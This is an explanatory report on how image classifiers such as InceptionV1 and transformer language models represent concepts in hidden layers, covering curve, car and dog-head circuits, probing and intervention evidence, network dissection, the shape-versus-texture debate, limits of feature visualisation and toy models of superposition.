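# How Image Networks and Language Models Represent Concepts in Their Hidden Layers

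## Neurons, activations and features in the two kinds of network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that connect each layer to the next, until the outputs are right often enough, so nobody writes the contents of the hidden layers by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what these layers compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over many units, through the image networks of the 2010s, to present-day language models.

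Researchers describe image networks and language models rather differently. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports single units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that respond to curves, wheels or dog heads, and traces how a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows. Descriptions of language models tend to be more abstract, with a concept such as Texas or deception corresponding to a pattern across many units. Researchers picture this pattern as an arrow or a curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. But some units in language models are about as concrete as a curve detector. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports units in retrained versions of GPT-2 that activate on one particular letter, or just after a comma. Some of the apparent difference could also come from how the two kinds of network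 are built, trained and studied.

### A photograph in a convolutional classifier

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the dimensions of each layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 numbers in all. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and sums the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

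Next comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones alone. For one filter at one position the whole computation is

a = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the patch of input, w the filter's weights and b the bias. The result, a, is an activation. A neuron in a convolutional network means one such filter with its output at every position (engineers call this a channel). Since the weights are the same everywhere, a curve at the top left of a photograph and an identical curve at the bottom right activate the same neuron, at different places in its grid of outputs.

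Pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. After another round of filters and pooling come nine "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack their outputs. As the grid shrinks from 112 positions across to 7, the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024, and each remaining position depends on a larger part of the photograph. At the end, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a last layer of weights turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 class scores. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The classes include Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which most people would struggle to tell apart, so a network trained to distinguish them is likely to develop many detectors for the parts of dogs.

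### A sentence in a transformer

GPT-type language models are transformers that predict what comes next in a text. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 1,600 numbers.

The embedding is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. This is a running vector, one for each token, which passes through a stack of identical blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and both of them add their output to the stream instead of replacing it:

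x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention moves information between tokens. In the example, an attention head can copy something about "2000" into the stream at the last token, "is", where the model has to make its prediction. The MLP layer works on each token separately, and it contains the neurons. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Gurnee and colleagues write it as

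MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ contains one row of weights per neuron, which multiplies the stream, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is an activation function with the same role as the ReLU. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. W₂ turns the neurons' activations back into a vector for the stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned to count years, "2001" gets the highest probability.

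A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds one extra token, called CLS, that gathers information from the others, and it computes the class scores from the CLS token at the last layer.

A ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately, so individual neurons have a distinct role in the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream do not. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect any single one of its 1,600 coordinates to mean something, and anyone who studies the stream has to consider combinations of coordinates from the outset. The impression that image networks have "units for things" while language models have "directions" may come partly from which parts of each network researchers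 studied.

Scale has also shaped the methods. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that hosted the early work on circuits, and the journal's contributors thought a group of people could examine them one at a time. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), or 307,200 in total. For OpenAI's 2023 project *language models can explain neurons in language models*, researchers had another model, GPT-4, write a description of every one. GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, is very small by current standards.

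### Features, concepts and directions

A concept is a category or idea that people use, such as dog, Texas or deception. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine-grained texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a combination that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected such a detector and had to coin a name for it.

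Researchers use the word "feature" less consistently than these definitions suggest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that they apply it to individual neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the content that a network represents from the vehicle inside the network that carries it, since the word is used for both. This report uses "feature" only for the content. The vehicle may be a neuron, a direction or something more complicated.

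A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If a layer has n neurons, their activations for one input form a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which is a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction v is another list of n numbers, and the product

v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

measures how far the point lies along it. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0. Other directions matter because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things (one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs), and because networks appear to pack in more features than they have neurons by letting directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

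In image networks, an object archetype is a general pattern that many different instances of a kind of object match, rather than a stored picture of a particular one. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that activates for dog heads across many breeds, whether they face left or right.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) show that a network can keep two tasks partly separate even when its individual neurons don't look specialised. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on a set of laboratory-style tasks, and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored how cleanly they could damage either task while sparing the other, with 0 meaning no selective damage. Switching off chosen neurons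 scored 0.59 in networks with the activation function softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but 0.00 in networks with the S-shaped function tanh. When they first rotated the axes of the tanh networks and switched off groups of directions, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation brought it to 0.47. With the same tasks, changing the activation function was enough to remove the specialised neurons, while much of the separation survived in other directions. They report a similar pattern in pretrained image models, for the content and style of a picture, and in language models, for grammar and meaning, though there they judged the separation largely by which inputs ended up close together, a weaker test than switching things off.

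### Representation and storage

A network represents a concept such as "dog" in its activations and stores what it has learned about that concept in its weights. Activations exist only while the network processes a particular input. For example, InceptionV1 has a dog-head neuron whose activation is high for a photograph of a beagle and lower for one of a teapot. The weights, about 7 million in InceptionV1 and 1.5 billion in GPT-2 XL, persist between inputs, so they must hold whatever the network has learned about dogs or capital cities.

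A transformer's MLP neuron has two sets of weights. Its row of W₁ determines which residual stream vectors activate it, and its column of W₂ determines what it adds to the stream when active. Examining either set can be informative even without running the model on any input. By examining output weights, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that lowers the probability of every whole number between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years.

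### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about what a network represents rest on three sorts of test, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The simplest way to find what a unit responds to is to run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate it most. Olah and colleagues paired this with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. It is easy to read too much into the top few examples. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored best in the OpenAI project. When they fed in words that fitted a neuron's description, the neuron activated 64% of the time. The description covered half of the words that activated the neuron. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate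 on an instance of "Thursday", but did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Even a perfect description of this kind would cover only what activates the neuron. As OpenAI acknowledged, it would not explain what the neuron does to the rest of the network.

A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher records activations for many inputs with known labels, such as sentences in the past and present tense, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a property can be decodable even when it is no use for the model's task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense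 could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of the models with 82% accuracy, the same as after ordinary training. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the starting vectors were random instead, accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The third test is to change an activation during the computation and see how the output changes. In a version described by Huang and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and saves a neuron's activation, then runs it on "The year after 2023 is" with the saved value in place of that neuron's activation. If the neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron had such an effect, and on most tasks the neurons picked out by GPT-4's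 descriptions did no better than neurons chosen at random. Larger groups did have an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Freiesleben defines a part of a model as representing a concept if it activates along with instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

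Information that a probe can decode from a network's activations does not always affect the network's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count the black squares and rectangles in images containing one to ten of them, until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe given the activations of a single patch containing an object could report the total number of objects in the image with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang transplanted such a patch's activations from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one, the model still answered "one". In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same transplant changed the answer to "two". Their tentative explanation is that by the last layers attention has stopped carrying information from the patches to the CLS token, so information remaining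 in the patches no longer affects the answer. They tested only one model and twenty pairs of images, which is enough to show that this gap between decoding and use exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. The gap also exists in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into candidate features, to study a probe for truthful and deceptive answers. Many of the features that the probe relied on had little influence on the model's answers, while a smaller set affected both the probe and the answers.

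## How image networks build detectors for wheels, cars and dogs

InceptionV1 learns from photographs that each carry a single label, such as "Siberian husky". No label marks a curve or a snout, but detectors for both form in the hidden layers during training, presumably because they help tell the classes apart. Each layer builds its detectors from those in the layer before, and the features progress from edges in the first layers to curves, then parts of objects, and then whole objects in the last layers. The nine Inception modules are named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b.

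### From edges to curves

Most neurons in the first layer respond to edges or to the contrast between two colours. An edge detector has positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other. On an evenly lit patch, the two halves cancel and the activation is about zero. When the positive side is bright and the negative side is dark, the activation is high. These filters, known as Gabor filters, appear in the first layer of almost every vision model trained on natural images. In the second layer, some neurons add an edge detector and its reverse, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The third layer has detectors for short lines and very small curves.

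The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied most closely are in layer mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The response is stronger if the colours on the two sides of the curve differ. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations.

The weights show how such a neuron works. A neuron that detects an arch, for example, receives input from detectors for smaller curves in the previous module, each through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. If a small-curve detector has the same orientation as the neuron, the large positive weights in its grid also form an arch. A small piece of curve running in the right direction at any point along this arch therefore raises the neuron's activation. Small curves that bend the opposite way lower it, because their detectors connect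 to the neuron through negative weights at the same points. For a neuron that responds to a rotated arch, the whole pattern of weights is rotated too.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four rest on inputs and the neurons' responses to them, and three on the weights:

1. Feature visualisation, applied to one of these neurons, reliably produces an image of curves.
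2. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Computer-drawn curves activate the neuron only near its own orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. If one gradually rotates a photograph that activates one neuron, its activation fades while that of the next neuron in the family rises.
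5. The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves, as in the arch example, and contain no obvious sign of a second cause of activation.
6. The neurons in later layers that draw on the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. One can set all the weights by hand, following this understanding of the method, and get neurons that behave much like the learned ones.

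Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the last of these in *Curve Circuits*. Their hand-built neurons roughly matched the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence, since a wrong account of how the natural neurons detect curves would be unlikely to produce a working copy. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the seven arguments together still don't rule out a rare second kind of input that activates the neurons.

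Few other neurons have been studied this closely. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team understood the later layers, which contain the car and dog detectors, less well.

### A car from windows and wheels

A neuron in mixed4c, the fifth of the nine modules, responds to cars. Olah and colleagues found that it uses detectors from the previous layers for car windows at the top of the patch it covers and for wheels at the bottom. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) checked this by generating an image, for each position in the neuron's grid of weights, of what the weights there respond to collectively. The images showed window-like features above wheel-like ones. *Pruning for feature preserving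 circuits in CNNs* (2022), which develops an automatic way of finding such circuits, treats the car detector as a typical example.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a wheel or window detector outputs 1 if its part is present and 0 if not, and that the car neuron has a weight of +1 for a wheel below, +1 for a window above and −1 for a wheel above, with a bias of −1.5:

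a = max(0, wheel below + window above − wheel above − 1.5)

| Input | Sum before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wheel alone, below | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down car | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 0 |

Because of the bias, the neuron activates only when both parts are present, since either one alone falls short of 1.5. The negative weight matters when there are wheels both above and below, as with a stack of tyres next to a window. It lowers the sum for this scene from 0.5, the same as a car's, to −0.5, so the activation is 0. The upside-down car would score zero even without the negative weight.

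Real activations can take values other than 0 and 1. If the wheel detector outputs 2 for an especially clear wheel, the toy neuron reaches 0.5 even with no window. A neuron like this adds up evidence, so strong evidence for one part can make up for the absence of another.

Reading weights in this way requires knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where one has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. They mostly use feature visualisations as the names.

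InceptionV1 also has narrow layers inside its modules that compress many channels into a few. To measure how one wide layer connects to the next, researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU in between. This can hide a connection completely. For example, some neurons in mixed3b detect the boundaries of objects. They respond to fine texture on the left with smooth texture on the right, and also to the reverse. An earlier neuron for fine texture strongly influences both cases, but with opposite signs at any given position. These influences cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the earlier neuron seems to have no effect.

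The car neuron in layer mixed4c responds to little besides cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs.

### Dog heads facing left and right

About a hundred of InceptionV1's classes are breeds of dog. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. Most of the circuit consists of two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and the other for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, so evidence for one direction lowers the activation for the other. Some neurons in these pathways respond to a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. At the end, both pathways have positive weights to the same neurons, which therefore respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

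One can write a minimal version, again as an illustration. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), H = L + R

A head facing left (l = 1, r = 0) gives H = 1, and so does a head facing right. If the evidence for both is equally strong, as it might be for a jumble of eyes, fur and noses, then L, R and H are all zero. This is the logical operation "exclusive or". The real circuit only partly behaves this way because it also has more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.

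The network could have detected heads facing either way more simply, with a neuron that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate. There is some evidence that the network uses the pathways. In his talk, Olah reported that removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

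An object archetype could be a single template that every instance resembles to some degree, or a union of several templates for different cases, and InceptionV1 uses both. A curve detector is close to a single template because it responds to one arrangement of small curves in one orientation, with some tolerance. The dog-head neuron is a union of at least two templates, each an arrangement of parts that have their own detectors. Even the second-layer neurons that respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker are small unions. Olah and colleagues note that the image that best activates the dog-head neuron has a geometry impossible for a real dog, as one might expect from an image that satisfies several cases at once.

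The same wiring that combines left-facing dogs with right-facing dogs could also combine them with the fronts of cars, and some of the network's neurons do respond to such mixtures. We therefore can't tell from the wiring alone whether the cases belong together. We regard the two views of a dog's head as one concept because they are views of the same kind of thing, and treating them alike helps the network classify images because they usually call for the same label.

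### Counting detectors with labelled images

The examples so far come from close study of a single network, and researchers chose them partly because they were striking. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed a way to count detectors automatically. They combined several datasets into one collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

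For each neuron, the method finds the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above this level. Then it compares the marked area with the area labelled as each concept:

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if their IoU score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but high scores are impossible for large objects. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels, the score can't be higher than 0.1, even if every active pixel is in the right place. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012,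 people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

Neuron counts support the idea of a progression from simple features to objects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted AlexNet's neurons by human descriptions. Between the second and fifth convolutional layers, which both have 256 neurons, the number responding to colours fell from 45 to 12 and the number responding to objects rose from 22 to 114. The first two layers had no neurons for parts of objects, and the other three had between 13 and 17 each.

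Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found that detectors for parts appear slightly earlier than detectors for whole objects in VGG-16, a network they trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. In the last convolutional layer, neurons matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, they matched 28 classes of object and 25 kinds of part. The training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", but one neuron had become an aeroplane detector. A simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

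They also tested whether the network depends on these neurons. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four of the layer's 512 neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results were similar on average across all the scene classes. In this network, at least, the object detectors contribute to the decision.

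In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues found that single neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer detected more concepts than random combinations of those neurons did, although earlier work had suggested that the two were equally interpretable. They multiplied the activations of the layer's 256 neurons by a random rotation matrix, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old neurons. This reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

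The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on the original and the rotated activations, accuracy was nearly the same, at 51.9% and 51.7% respectively. So the network would work about as well with features in arbitrary directions, but training had aligned many of them with single neurons. One likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. However, the test compares neurons only with random directions, and carefully chosen directions could still be better than either.

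The number of detectors also depends on training. Networks trained on scenes had more kinds of detector than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by predicting the order of video frames, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet but left its accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets features drift away from the axes more easily. The list of labels limits all these counts, because a neuron that detects something not on the list scores badly even if it responds consistently.

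### Shape or texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found evidence that image networks rely more on texture than on shape, although the car and dog-head circuits suggest that networks recognise objects by the shape and arrangement of their parts. They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used later network.

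The training images seem to be the main cause. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most object parts whole. The right class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones. Ordinary ImageNet training apparently lets a network classify images quite well from tiny local patterns, so there is less pressure to learn the overall shape.

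Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment with mixed images was flawed in three ways. First, the "texture" carried over colours and small shapes, including pieces of outline. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. Third, the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

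In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels across, disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP ViT is a version that learned from images paired with text.

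| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy on images with little texture but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on images without local shape. The same architecture did far better with modern training, and CLIP ViT came close to humans in every column. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

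This method also has weaknesses. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. None of the filters removes exactly one kind of information. Modern training often includes distortions that resemble the shuffling, so some networks may have been trained on similar images. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of their photographs from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They did not report results for InceptionV1.

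Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a photograph filled with bottles as a texture because its statistics are roughly the same everywhere, even though each bottle has a shape. A network that relies on small shapes could therefore look biased towards texture in their test and towards local shape in the later one. I think this is the most plausible reading of the two experiments.

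 It also fits the detectors in InceptionV1, where wheels, eyes and snouts are all local shapes.

The results are harder to reconcile with the car circuit, where the arrangement of parts matters. A ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the pieces of the 3 by 3 grid were shuffled, so it can often classify an image without the overall layout. Some neurons may still respond to the layout, because a network can contain a neuron that requires windows above wheels and still classify an image as a car from a wheel and a headlight in separate places.

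Image networks can also use an object's surroundings to identify it. OpenAI described an image classifier that had learned to tell woks from frying pans partly by the food nearby. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the classifier mislabel it 45% of the time.

### What feature visualisations can show

Many of the names in this section, such as "wheel detector" and "dog-head detector", come partly from feature visualisation. The program behind it starts with an image of random noise, x, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, a(x). It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

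x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) is the list of effects, one per pixel value, and η sets the size of the step. Extra constraints keep the image from turning into meaningless speckle. Olah and colleagues value the method for showing cause and effect, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. Photographs show this less directly, because a neuron that is active for photographs of dogs might be responding to the grass in them.

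Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, questioned how much feature visualisations reveal about a network's response to photographs. They generated visualisations for the class neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 and fed them back into the network. If the visualisation for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. In each layer, they compared the activations from visualisations and photographs of the same class, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, including the layers that supposedly detect textures and many object parts, and rose only in the last third.

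They also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. A visualisation approximates the input that activates a neuron most, but two neurons can reach their maximum and minimum activations at the same inputs and behave differently everywhere else. Even someone who knows both inputs, and knows that the function is a neural network, can't be sure whether the activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations no longer reflect how it handles photographs.

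The proof concerns the worst case, and visualisation may be more reliable for neurons in trained networks. The similarity test covered only the class neurons in the last layer, so it isn't direct evidence against the visualisations of curve detectors. Experiments with drawn curves and hand-set weights also support those visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore what a neuron might respond to, and other methods to confirm it.

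By that standard, the evidence for the dog-head neuron is weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors. In his talk, Olah considered whether one such neuron, in mixed4b, might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. He settled the question with a feature visualisation, which showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged together. This shows that the arrangement can activate the neuron strongly, but not that a photograph must contain it to activate the neuron. A more direct test would be to show the network computer-generated dog heads from many angles, an option Olah and colleagues mention, and then the same heads with the eyes and snout moved out of place.

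## Why one neuron can respond to several things

Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of pattern. The best-known example is 4e:55, neuron number 55 in mixed4e, the seventh of the nine modules. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers have given two main explanations for these neurons. Either the network uses one neuron for several unrelated features to save space, or the features have something in common that people overlooked.

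### Neuron 4e:55 and the car among the dogs

The feature visualisations of 4e:55 contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the neuron was detecting these different things, "not some subtle shared feature". By contrast, according to the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on the technique, many neurons in the same layer, mixed4e, react to multiple concepts, but these usually still look similar.

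Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. A weight from a wheel detector to a car detector has an obvious meaning. But if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such a network into one with pure features, or to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons.

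Olah and colleagues based their explanation for these neurons on the car detector in mixed4c, whose strongest connections lead to several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and thought it saved space. If a car activates a combination of dog neurons that no dog would activate, a later neuron could recover "car" by adding up that combination, and the layer wouldn't need a separate car neuron. On this account, the dog neurons respond to cars only because the network needed somewhere to represent the car feature.

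### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out whether such packing ever happens. The input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear or a mention of a famous person. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

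h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature in the compressed layer, h. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each of these directions. The bias b and the ReLU then clean up the result. Training minimises the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so mistakes about important features cost more. Elhage and colleagues also controlled how sparse the features were. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high S mimics the world in one respect, since most photographs contain no car and most sentences don't mention Texas.

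As a simple example, suppose three features are represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and b is zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is cos 120° = −0.5, so WᵀW has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

| Input x | WᵀWx | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
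| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel out. Without the ReLU, a single active feature would leave errors of −0.5 in the other two outputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU, and it kept the m most important features and dropped the rest.

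Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. For simplicity, suppose that an active feature always has the value 1, that all three features are equally important, and that each is active with probability p. The average error with three arrows is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third, with the bias filling in its average value, has an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 5% of the time, the three arrows have an error of about 0.004 and the alternative about 0.048, twelve times as much. If each is active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so dropping a feature is better. The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

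A feature's importance affects whether it shares dimensions with others. If the third feature hardly mattered, dropping it would do little harm, while including it would still blur the other two. Elhage and colleagues saw this in networks they trained with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning rarely zero, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last. The first features to share a dimension were pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and more complicated arrangements followed.

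The coordinates of h look polysemantic. If the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, although the three features have nothing in common. But h has no activation function of its own, so rotating the three arrows together would not change the output. In this respect, h resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that computed absolute values while in superposition, which suggests that layers of neurons can use superposition too. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

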